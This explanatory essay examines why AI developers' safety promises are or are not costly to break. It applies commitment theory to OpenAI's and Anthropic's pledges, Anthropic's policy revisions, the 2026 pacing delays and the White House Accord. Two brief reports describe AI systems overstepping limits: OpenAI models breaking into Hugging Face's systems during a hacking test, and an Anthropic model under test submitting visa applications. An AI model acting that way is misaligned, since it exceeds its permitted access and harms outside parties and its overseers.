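# Staked commitments: what makes AI developers' safety promises costly to break

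## What makes a safety promise costly to break?

A staked commitment is a promise backed by something the promiser would lose by breaking it. In AI governance, the promisers are developers, companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. They promise to test models for dangerous abilities, or to hold back a model that proves too dangerous. They can stake control of their board, money, executives' pay or their legal protection on these promises. Economists and scholars of international conflict developed the theory of such commitments from the 1950s onwards to explain why one party should believe what another says about its future conduct.

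### Cheap talk

Suppose a developer promises not to release any model that fails a stated test, such as a test of whether the model can help a novice make a biological weapon. A developer that means to keep this promise will gladly make it, but so will one that plans to drop it as soon as a rival releases something better. Both want regulators to hold off and customers to sign up, and neither loses anything by making the promise. An outsider who hears it therefore learns little about which sort of developer made it.

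*Cheap Talk*, a lecture for an MIT course (Wolitzky, 2024), treats cheap talk as a message that does not itself affect anyone's payoff, so the speaker loses nothing directly by making or breaking it. Every game with such messages has a "babbling equilibrium," in which the messages carry no information, and in some games this is the only kind of equilibrium. This happens, for example, when the sender wants the same response whatever the truth is, and a developer asking for trust is in roughly that position.

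Farrell and Rabin (1996), however, argue in *Cheap Talk* that costless statements can sometimes be credible, and Wolitzky explains that they can convey information when the two sides' interests partly align. A developer has its own reasons to avoid a catastrophe, so its promise may carry some information. But the two sides' interests are most likely to diverge when the promise matters most, after a valuable model has failed the test.

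A costly signal is an act or promise that is informative because an insincere sender would lose too much by sending it. The developer could turn its promise about the test into a costly signal by signing a contract to pay $2 billion to a medical charity if it releases a model that has failed. The $2 billion is the stake, which the developer loses if it breaks the promise; in other cases the stake may be control, pay or legal protection. Releasing a failed model is the trigger, the event that counts as a breach and puts the stake at risk. The charity, which can sue for the money, is the enforcer, the person or body able to establish a breach and take the stake. If the contract lets the developer cancel on thirty days' notice, the developer has a way out, a lawful means of amending, waiving or ending the commitment without losing the stake.

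### Binding oneself

*An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) gives the classic account of how a stake makes a statement believable. It imagines a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house and a seller who knows this. If the buyer announces that he will pay no more than $16,000, the seller has no reason to believe him, since he would still gain by paying $19,000. But the buyer could make an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying at $19,000 would then gain him $1,000 and lose him $5,000, so he would do better to walk away. His announcement is now true, and the seller must accept his offer or lose the sale. Schelling drew the paradoxical lesson that a bargainer can gain power over an opponent by giving up some of his own freedom to choose.

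The seller can try to undo the bet by offering the third party a modest sum to release the buyer and threatening to sell at $16,000 otherwise, which would leave the third party with nothing. A third party who cares only about money should accept. To prevent this, Schelling suggested choosing a third party who is hard to reach, betting with so many people that buying them all off costs too much, or using an institution that depends on its reputation for never renegotiating. A safety promise has the same weakness if its enforcer can gain by releasing the developer from it.

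A developer makes a safety promise to earn trust, whereas a buyer who places a bet is trying to win a negotiation. Schelling treated promises meant to earn trust separately. They are necessary whenever an agreement leaves one side with an incentive to cheat, and they depend on the promiser facing some penalty. He noted that textbooks list the "right" to be sued among a corporation's legal privileges. This right is useful because a company that nobody could sue would find it hard to borrow or sign contracts. A contractor with no assets to pay damages has the same difficulty.

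The terms of the promise also have to refer to something that others can observe. In 1950 the Economic Cooperation Administration, the US agency that ran the Marshall Plan, announced that it would give larger allotments of aid to countries with sound policies and smaller ones to the rest. Schelling judged the plan implausible because the agency had not fixed the base figures, so nobody could have checked afterwards whether it had added or subtracted anything. A promise to release "only safe models" has the same defect. A promise about the score on a named test can be checked, but it commits the developer to the score, while the public cares about the danger. If the developer decides for itself whether a model has failed, it can also back out by reinterpreting the test, without admitting that it broke its word.

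### Hostages in exchange

Oliver Williamson extended the idea from bargaining to ordinary commerce in a 1983 article on "using hostages to support exchange." A hostage here is anything of value that one party hands over, or agrees to lose, if it fails to perform. In *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985), Williamson reworked the argument as a model of a supplier who must invest in specialized equipment before knowing whether the buyer will confirm the order.

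Here is an example of the model with invented numbers. The buyer will find out later what the product is worth to it, and any value between $0 and $100 is equally likely. The supplier must first spend $10 on equipment that has no other use, and then $30 to make the product. If the buyer can cancel for free, half of all orders fall through and the supplier needs a price of $50 to break even. The buyer then cancels whenever the product is worth less than $50 to it, even though the product is worth making at any value above $30. If the buyer instead agrees to pay the supplier $10 when it cancels, the break-even price falls to $40. The buyer then takes delivery whenever the product is worth more than $30 to it, and its average gain rises from $12.50 to $14.50.

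So the buyer benefits from making it expensive for itself to cancel. A developer might volunteer a stake for the same commercial reason, since investors, customers or officials may offer better terms to a company whose promise they can rely on. In his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics*, Williamson (2009) went further and argued that some transactions would never take place without credible commitments. He counted hostages, disclosure, auditing and specialized ways of settling disputes among the supports for such commitments.

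In the simplest game that *Commitments by Hostage Posting* (Raub 2009) describes, one party decides whether to trust and the other then decides whether to abuse that trust. The hostage binds if it is worth more to the promiser than the extra gain from abusing trust. Its worth to the other side doesn't affect whether it binds, but it does affect how well a victim who receives the hostage is compensated. It can also cause trouble. Williamson pointed out that a party who stands to collect the hostage may contrive a breach to keep it. In the invented contract above, the charity would gain $2 billion if a court found that the developer had broken its promise, so the developer would want someone other than the charity to decide whether a model had failed.

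### Four kinds of cost

Signals can be costly in other ways. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) sorts the costs into four kinds, by whether the sender incurs them now or later and whether their size depends on what the sender does afterward. In October 2023, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) applied these four kinds to AI in a brief called *Decoding Intentions*, the source of the examples below.

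| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Does later conduct change the cost? | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes: the sender pays only if it breaks its word | Public commitments to test and evaluate models |
| Sunk costs | Now | No | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Later, at once or over time | No | Sustained verification of AI systems, or tools that account for the use of AI chips in data centers |
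| Reducible costs | Now | Yes: the sender can offset the cost by following through | Investments in more interpretable models, whose workings people can inspect |

Quek's examples are military. If the United States builds a nuclear base abroad to show that it will defend an ally, construction is a sunk cost and maintenance is an installment cost. Bomb shelters for civilians are a reducible cost because they are expensive now but would limit the damage of a later war, which makes a threat to fight more believable. By the same logic, a developer that has already paid to make its models easier to inspect will spend less to keep a promise to inspect them.

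A public commitment to test models, the example given of tying hands, looks much like the bare promise that counted as cheap talk. The developer has staked its reputation only if customers, staff or legislators would notice a broken promise and punish it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines a related problem, how the United States could assure rival states that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. The paper observes that reputation restrains a state only while others will have later opportunities to impose consequences. Similarly, a developer that expected one release to put it far ahead of its competitors would have less reason to worry about what customers thought of it afterwards.

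Quek also tested the four kinds on 1,707 American adults in December 2017. They read that one country had threatened another with war over territory, and that the threat involved a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. They then rated how likely the country was to carry it out. Tied hands, sunk costs and installment costs made the threat more credible only when the cost was 10, while reducible costs also made it more credible at 2. This is weak evidence about developers, because a threat between imaginary countries differs greatly from a company's promise about a product, but it suggests that a token stake may not persuade anyone.

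### A simple model of when a promise binds

A small model brings the stake, the enforcer and the way out together. It is an illustration with invented numbers and does not estimate the position of any real company. Let G be the developer's gain from breaking the promise, S the stake, p the chance that the enforcer establishes the breach and takes the stake, and A the cost of the cheapest way out. Compared with keeping the promise, breaking it openly is worth G − p × S on average, and using the way out before releasing the model is worth G − A. The developer keeps its promise when both amounts are negative:

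G < p × S and G < A

In the contract with the charity, S is $2 billion. If p is 0.6 and releasing the failed model would bring in $500 million more than holding it back, then p × S is $1.2 billion and an open breach would leave the developer $700 million worse off on average. If the cheapest way out costs $1 billion, perhaps because the developer would have to buy the consent of many separate parties, taking it would also lose money, so the developer keeps the promise. If it costs $50 million, the developer pays it, releases the model and comes out $450 million ahead. The promise then fails with the same stake and the same enforcer, and raising the stake to $20 billion would not prevent this.

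The probability p covers several steps. The enforcer has to learn that the model failed and that the developer released it anyway, then win in court and collect. An 80 percent chance of learning this and a 75 percent chance of winning and collecting give a p of 0.6. If the developer keeps its test results private and the chance of learning falls to 30 percent, p drops to 0.225 and p × S to $450 million, which is less than the gain. Disclosure can therefore matter as much as the size of the penalty. The value of A also has to include private deals. A charity that doubted its chances in court might agree in advance to free the developer from its obligation for $300 million, as the third party to Schelling's bet could, and at that price this promise fails.

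A sincere developer may have reason to pledge less than it can. In the simplest hostage game, a promiser would post a hostage of any value, which Raub considers implausible because real hostages are usually limited. One likely reason for the limit is that a faulty test or a mistaken judge could make a developer lose its stake when it had done nothing wrong, and a larger stake means a larger loss. The model leaves out this risk and treats every stake as a sum of money, although control of a board or the trust of employees has no obvious price.

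### Costly acts and costly commitments

Suppose the same developer spends $100 million on a safety laboratory. Only a company with some interest in safety seems likely to do this, so the spending is evidence of what its leaders want at the time. But the money is gone whether or not they later release a model that has failed its test, so it lowers the payoff of every option equally and leaves their ranking unchanged. A costly commitment, unlike a costly act of this kind, changes what the developer stands to gain or lose by a later choice, and only the commitment enters into the two conditions of the model.

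Patell and Guest extend the objection to sunk costs. In their setting an aggressive state has even more to gain from being trusted than a restrained one, so it will incur the same sunk costs, wait until it is powerful and then do as it likes. The argument is weaker for companies, most of which are not waiting in this way. Two related difficulties apply to companies more strongly. First, the gain from breaking a promise can outgrow the stake. If G in the example rises from $500 million to $1.5 billion, the promise fails on both conditions, and a stake that looked large when the developer signed the contract is now too small. Second, intentions change, because executives leave and those who stay come to want other things. A laboratory built by one chief executive is poor evidence of the next one's intentions. A contract still binds the successor, provided that the stake has kept pace with the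 gain and nobody has found a cheap way to escape it.

### Company forms and safety policies

A certificate of incorporation is the legal document that creates a US company and sets its share classes and voting rights, including who elects the directors. Under Delaware law, which governs many large American companies, the board must ordinarily propose any change to the certificate and shareholders must approve it. The certificate can also require a larger majority or the consent of a particular class of shares. A promise in the certificate can therefore be harder to withdraw than a promise on a website. Anthropic, for example, has a special class of shares that lets a trust with no financial stake in the company elect directors. Lawyers often call the certificate a company's "charter," but the OpenAI Charter is a 2018 statement of principles and has no part in creating the company.

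A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of those the company affects and a stated public purpose. Anthropic has this form, and so does OpenAI's for-profit company. In an ordinary corporation, directors who gave up a large profit by withholding a model for safety reasons might have to defend the decision as good for shareholders in the long run. Directors of a public benefit corporation can defend it more easily. But directors who weigh the same interests and decide to release the model may also have met their legal duty, since that duty is to balance the interests.

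A safety policy is a developer's published document setting out which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Such policies typically name levels of dangerous ability and the safeguards a model needs before release once it reaches them, so a promise about a failed test usually appears in one. Unless a law or a contract prevents it, the developer can rewrite its own policy, and A may then be no more than some bad publicity.

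A document's label is thus a poor guide to how firmly it binds. The same four questions apply to a board seat, a sum of money, an executive's bonus or a legal duty: what is at stake, what triggers its loss, who enforces it, and how the developer can get out of the commitment.

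## How have promises with nothing formally at stake fared?

Most safety promises developers have made so far carry no formal stake, so a company that breaks one risks only its standing with customers, staff and the public. Companies' record of keeping these promises is the baseline for judging whether a formal stake improves compliance.

### Scores for the 2023 and 2024 pledges

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to search their models for dangerous behavior by attacking them ("red-teaming"), to report what the models can and cannot do, and to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft.

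Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. Each of the 16 companies scored 1 on an indicator if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done the thing described, and 0 if not. The average score was 53 percent, with OpenAI highest at 83 percent and Apple lowest at 13 percent. The six highest scorers, all with at least 60 percent, were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Companies did worst on guarding model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

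A zero means the researchers found too little public evidence, which doesn't show that the company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments was about publishing anything, and a company may have good reason to keep its security arrangements private. Some signatories hardly develop models, so the commitment on weights was a poor fit for them. Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. High scores are also uncertain evidence that the pledge worked, because a company that tests its models might have done so anyway. Wang and colleagues recommended that signatories of future pledges report what they have done, perhaps after six months, partly so that outsiders can tell whether the pledge changed anything.

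The next large set of pledges was more demanding. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies told the British and South Korean governments that they would set limits on acceptable risk. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, they also promised not to develop or deploy a system whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce. They had until the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, to publish safety policies. When the date came, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported that most of the 16, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, had not done everything they had promised. This test is strict, because a company that missed one component fails just as one that published nothing does, so the result is hard to compare with the 53 percent for the White House pledges. Still, most signatories fell short on a pledge that was unusually easy to check, because it had a due date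 and required a document. Missing the date brought them some bad publicity but no financial loss.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to find ways to control AI systems much more capable than people. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and the researcher Jan Leike led it. OpenAI promised to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had "secured to date" to this work over four years.

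By May 2024 OpenAI had disbanded the team. Fortune (2024) cited about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said that OpenAI had never provided the 20 percent. They said its leaders repeatedly turned down requests for chips, even though the team's total use never came close to the promised amount. A New Yorker investigation later put the team's share at 1 to 2 percent, as summarized in daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*.

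OpenAI left the terms of its promise unclear, so how badly it broke the promise depends on how the terms are read. One person quoted by Quartz said the company never settled whether the team would get 20 percent in each of the four years or 5 percent. The phrase "secured to date" also tied the pledge to the chips OpenAI had secured by July 2023, while its supply kept growing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power a year by then and was later using 300. It would have owed the team 20 units a year if the pledge meant 20 percent annually, which is nearly 7 percent of the later total, but only 5 units, or less than 2 percent, if it meant 5 percent annually. A share of 1 to 2 percent might therefore almost have met the pledge. In a 2024 letter answering questions about its safety practices, OpenAI gave another reading, describing the 20 percent as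 a commitment to AI safety rather than to one team.

Schelling's objection to the Marshall Plan allotments also applies here. OpenAI had not published the starting figure, so outsiders could not check the result. The team had no contract to enforce, so it could only ask for chips and complain when it didn't get them.

OpenAI's staff eventually penalized the company by leaving. Sutskever resigned in May 2024 and Leike followed within days, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). By August the company had lost many more of its researchers on the safety of very advanced AI, including cofounder John Schulman. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee, told Fortune (2024) that resignations had decimated their ranks. Losing scarce researchers does harm a company, but these departures came after the breach, did not restore the computing power,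 and removed the people inside OpenAI who were most likely to object to the next breach.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

OpenAI failed to deliver on a pledge it never formally withdrew, while Anthropic openly rewrote its own. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to apply the safeguards required for their level of danger.

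Anthropic's promise said from the start that the company might loosen the restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In the October 2024 version, Anthropic added a broader exception, under which it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. In May 2025, shortly before releasing the first model under its third level of safeguards, it narrowed that level's security standard to exclude theft by some of its own staff. Each change needed the approval of Anthropic's board, but no outsider's consent.

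Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released on February 24, 2026, dropped the general promise to pause. According to the new text, as quoted by PC Gamer, a pause by one developer while others carried on "could result in a world that is less safe." Anthropic still promises to delay development, but only if its leaders believe both that the company is ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. Under the old wording, an outsider who knew a model's test results and safeguards could in principle have told whether a pause was due, whereas that now depends on what Anthropic's leaders think of their competitors.

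Anthropic's main reason was that stopping alone would leave less careful developers in front. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead." GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes a second reason, which lay more in the promise's design. Under the old policy, if Anthropic had found that a model had reached a higher level of danger, it would have needed very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so it had an incentive not to make that finding. A large penalty for reaching the threshold can therefore make a developer's own testing less honest, leaving the public knowing less about the danger than it would with no promise.

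In place of firm requirements, Anthropic (2026) said it would make its decisions more transparent and accountable, and it has since published risk reports, including a redacted one dated August 2026. Holden Karnofsky led work on the new version but was not at Anthropic when it made the original commitments. In 2024 he defended conditional commitments of this kind, though he warned that responsible companies might keep them while others did not. He now thinks that specific commitments were a mistake and prefers ambitious goals that a company works toward. He also objected to treating every revision as a breach of faith, arguing that companies that fear being attacked for any change will not admit mistakes. If he had thought changes should be so difficult, he said, he would have pushed for a far less ambitious policy.

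This argument has some merit, since a company that can never correct its policy will put little in it. But readers of the earlier versions could not have known that the pause was only a goal. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz treated the change as a question of trust and listed among the abandoned commitments a promise not to proceed when doing so would be dangerous. People had joined the company, or praised it to legislators, partly because of such statements. Anthropic also signed the Seoul pledge, which includes a similar promise not to develop models whose risks cannot be kept in check, and that promise was no harder to set aside.

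Any damage to Anthropic's reputation is hard to isolate, because two days later the company refused a Pentagon ultimatum and won much public support.

### Refusing the Pentagon's terms

Anthropic had held a contract worth up to $200 million with the US Department of Defense since July 2025. The company prohibited using its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved. In early 2026 the department demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose and gave Anthropic until February 27 to agree. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly refused on February 26.

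President Trump then told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain, a label that American officials had previously used only for firms linked to foreign adversaries. The label threatened Anthropic's sales to every company that does military work. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours. When Anthropic sued in March, its executives told the court that the government's actions could reduce its 2026 revenue by as much as several billion dollars. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures later that month, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the supply-chain label in a parallel case.

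Nobody could have sued Anthropic for giving in, so this is good evidence that a developer will sometimes bear a large cost to keep a promise it isn't legally bound to keep. Anthropic may not have expected so large a cost, since the threat of the supply-chain label was hard to believe before Hegseth carried it out. Anthropic also benefited, as Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store that weekend and hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed a letter supporting the two restrictions.

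Within three days, the same executives gave up one commitment and kept another at great expense. One plausible explanation is that breaking the one they kept would have been more visible. The Pentagon's demand was public and had a deadline, and anyone could understand what a surrender would mean, so staff and customers could have reacted at once. The pause was a conditional promise about a future model, and few people outside the company could have said when it applied. The risks of keeping each promise also differed, since refusing two uses endangered some revenue, while a long pause could have lost Anthropic its place among the leading developers.

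### Slowing down without a promise

Several developers slowed their work in 2026 although no promise required it. In July, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic announced temporary changes to its own pace around early September. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that these were a good first step, but the industry needed predictable and verifiable pacing instead of ad hoc decisions.

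The clearest case came on November 30, when Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that no incident had prompted the decision and that the company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably the model acts as its developers intend. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to safety.

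Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (reposted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group that models the pace of AI progress, considered the delay's effect on everyone else and estimated that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. Their response, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), welcomes the essay as a step in the right direction but argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development and probably an international agreement.

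The two figures can both be right because they measure different things. Anthropic may give up six weeks of its lead over competitors while the date when dangerous AI arrives hardly moves, because its smaller-scale research continues and other companies do not stop. The delay is stronger evidence of what Anthropic's leaders want than the 2 to 3 days alone would indicate, but it gives the public very little protection.

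It is also unclear whether the delay cost the company much on balance. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news, after dipping below their initial offering price the week before. This is weak evidence, since it covers one morning's trading and the essay contained several announcements, but investors evidently did not regard the delay as a disaster.

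In another of those announcements, Amodei proposed a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Anthropic itself will wait 14 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran both versions through the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. The 14-day wait postponed superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, by 37 days and the 60-day wait by only 126, because researchers would meanwhile keep working with the best model already in use. By these estimates, Anthropic has volunteered for much less than it wants the law to require of everyone. The estimates do not show that the 14-day wait matters more than the training delay, because they concern a different endpoint from the 2 to 3 days and a rule that applies to one model after another.

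Employees seem to have had some influence. In July, 1,386 people working at frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing AI development. They wrote that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down on its own. Anthropic later noted that some of its senior leaders and many of its employees had signed. Amodei describes a similar influence through recruitment. He asks people who accept a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then nearly always become more interested in the practice. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) likes the idea but suspects that some candidates name the practice because they think it will help them get hired.

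The November delay was an action Anthropic had already decided on when Amodei announced it, rather than a promise, and it commits the company to nothing beyond January. Anthropic had said publicly in February that promising to pause alone made no sense. In November it paused alone anyway, for a period it chose itself.

One promise with nothing formally at stake did produce results quickly. In September Amodei said that Anthropic would give outside evaluators access much like an employee's, and by the end of November it had begun working with them. This promise was easier to keep than a promise to pause, and a breach would have been easy to see.

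### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and executives of six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new term for AI in general. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that each company should establish:

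- internal controls that monitor what models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the others and sees that the company fixes problems

The accord created no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. It had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on the ones below (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

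| Deadline | Commitment | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether the company names a team |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Whether it names an auditor; the audit itself has no end date |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls | Whether the roadmap appears |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | Little, unless the company publishes the standards |
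| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | Whether the committee meets, if the company discloses it |

None of these deadlines had arrived by December 6, 2026, so no company could have missed one yet. Anthropic's work with outside evaluators gives it a head start on the third layer, but giving evaluators access is not necessarily the same as hiring an auditor to judge whether its controls work.

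The dates make this promise better than the 2023 one, which Wang and colleagues criticized for its vague wording. By New Year's Day anyone will be able to ask each company who its auditor is. But a company could meet the December deadlines by appointing an auditor, signing a contract and making an announcement. The companies only "will aim to" hold the January review, in the White House's words, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

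A company that misses a date forfeits no money and breaks no law, though it might anger the administration. The task force's first action followed an incident in which an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman cited by Gold (2026) in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. The task force told developers to report such incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated," as Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The Pentagon dispute shows that this government can hurt a developer badly without using a contract's penalty clause, but in that case it punished a company for keeping a restriction on the use of its model. Whether it would also punish a company for failing to hire an auditor depends on what officials want at the time, and the accord does not oblige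 them to do anything.

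## Did OpenAI's charter and nonprofit board bind the company?

OpenAI's early leaders backed their promise that its work would benefit humanity with more than their reputations. Between 2015 and 2019, they created a nonprofit with a legally binding purpose, capped investors' profits and gave the nonprofit's board control of the business. They also publicly promised to stop competing if a safer rival came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, and reserved AGI for the nonprofit to govern. OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." Investors and staff gave up little under these arrangements while the company was small. The serious tests came in November 2023, when the board dismissed the chief executive, and in 2024 and 2025, when the company set out to replace the whole structure.

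### The nonprofit's purpose

OpenAI's founders incorporated it in Delaware in December 2015 as a nonprofit "not organized for the private gain of any person." Since 2020 its certificate of incorporation has given its specific purpose as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. The stake is the nonprofit's property, which charity law obliges the directors to use for that purpose. State attorneys general can sue if the directors do not.

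The purpose forbids directors to enrich themselves but gives them little guidance about any particular model. Directors could cite it to justify releasing a risky model early, arguing that people will benefit sooner, or to justify holding the model back. In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, Lévesque (2026) compares OpenAI's language with very similar statements from Google DeepMind and Anthropic, two developers with quite different legal forms.

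Directors can amend a certificate, although charity law limits their freedom to redirect property that the nonprofit already holds. OpenAI's nonprofit kept its purpose in the 2025 restructuring, and the new for-profit company adopted the same mission. OpenAI did change the shorter mission statement on its annual tax return. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reported that the word "safely" had disappeared. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, dates that change to the 2024 return, which cut the statement to one sentence. Critics, including the *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), describe this as removing safety from the mission. It may well show how OpenAI now prefers to present itself, but the directors' legal duties come from the certificate, not the tax return.

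### The promise to stop and assist

In its Charter, published in April 2018, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race "without time for adequate safety precautions." It committed to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements but suggested that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years."

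Few companies have promised to give up so much, since keeping this promise could mean abandoning the product that OpenAI exists to build. But the triggering condition is loosely defined. Suppose a rival told OpenAI that it had a 60 percent chance of building AGI within 18 months. These figures would fit the typical condition, yet OpenAI could still reply that the rival was not value-aligned, that its estimate was too optimistic, or that OpenAI itself was closer. OpenAI would judge all three questions, and deciding them in its own favor would put its reputation at risk but no money, control or legal right. The Charter also has no amendment rule that would make the promise harder to drop.

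OpenAI has never publicly invoked the promise. The nearest known episode was in November 2023, when its board approached Anthropic about a merger during the crisis over Sam Altman's dismissal. The companies did not merge, and the directors gave no public sign that they were applying the Charter.

### Capped profits

In March 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary, controlled by the nonprofit, to raise money for computing power. Investors in the first round could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and later investors accepted lower limits. Any profit above the caps would go to the nonprofit. In a 2023 essay on planning for AGI, OpenAI wrote that the cap removed the incentive to "capture value without bound" and risk deploying something catastrophically dangerous.

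Under a 100-fold cap, an investor who put in $10 million could receive up to $1 billion. If her share of the profits came to $600 million, she would keep all of it, but if it came to $3 billion, the nonprofit would receive the $2 billion above the cap.

The cap could affect safety. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the company can take a cautious path that earns this investor $1 billion for certain, or a reckless one with an even chance of earning her $5 billion or nothing. Without a cap, she prefers the reckless path because it earns her $2.5 billion on average. The cap lowers that average to $500 million, so she prefers caution. But if the cautious path would earn her just $200 million, she prefers the reckless one with or without the cap. A cap this high therefore discourages recklessness only among investors who already expect returns near it. According to documents that The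 Information reported in 2024, the earliest investors could receive about $100 billion in total before they reached their caps.

OpenAI and its investors had agreed on the caps on investors' returns, and they could also agree to change them. The public, for whose benefit the nonprofit would have spent the excess, had no vote. Press reports in 2023 described an agreement to raise the caps by 20 percent a year from 2025, which would increase a 100-fold limit to more than 600-fold within ten years. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that it would remove the caps. Altman wrote that they had made sense when one developer looked likely to dominate, but not in a world with many great AGI companies.

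Investors' objections to the structure seem to have been real. OpenAI told California's attorney general in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that many potential investors had declined to join recent funding rounds because of its nonprofit governance. The economist Luigi Zingales doubted that a 100-fold limit on returns did much to hinder fundraising, and suspected that the aim of removing it was to override the nonprofit's mandate. The caps would reduce investors' returns only if OpenAI became extraordinarily profitable, so the pressure to remove them suggests that investors had started to take that outcome seriously by the time OpenAI abandoned the commitment.

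### The dismissal of Sam Altman

The nonprofit's directors could dismiss the chief executive by majority vote. In November 2023 the six directors were Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and the board's chair; Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist; and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo of Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and the AI policy researcher Helen Toner. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no board seat or vote. Investors had accepted an operating agreement under which the mission would "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit."

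On Friday, November 17, Sutskever and the three outsiders fired Altman and removed Brockman as chair. They said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no examples. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Microsoft found out only minutes before the public did, and Brockman resigned that evening.

Over the weekend, investors and executives pressed the board to bring Altman back. Employees had money at risk because a planned sale of their shares, which valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, was now in doubt. The directors negotiated but did not reinstate him. On Sunday night they replaced Murati, who had sided with Altman, with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming service Twitch. Within hours Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would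 lead a new AI research team at Microsoft.

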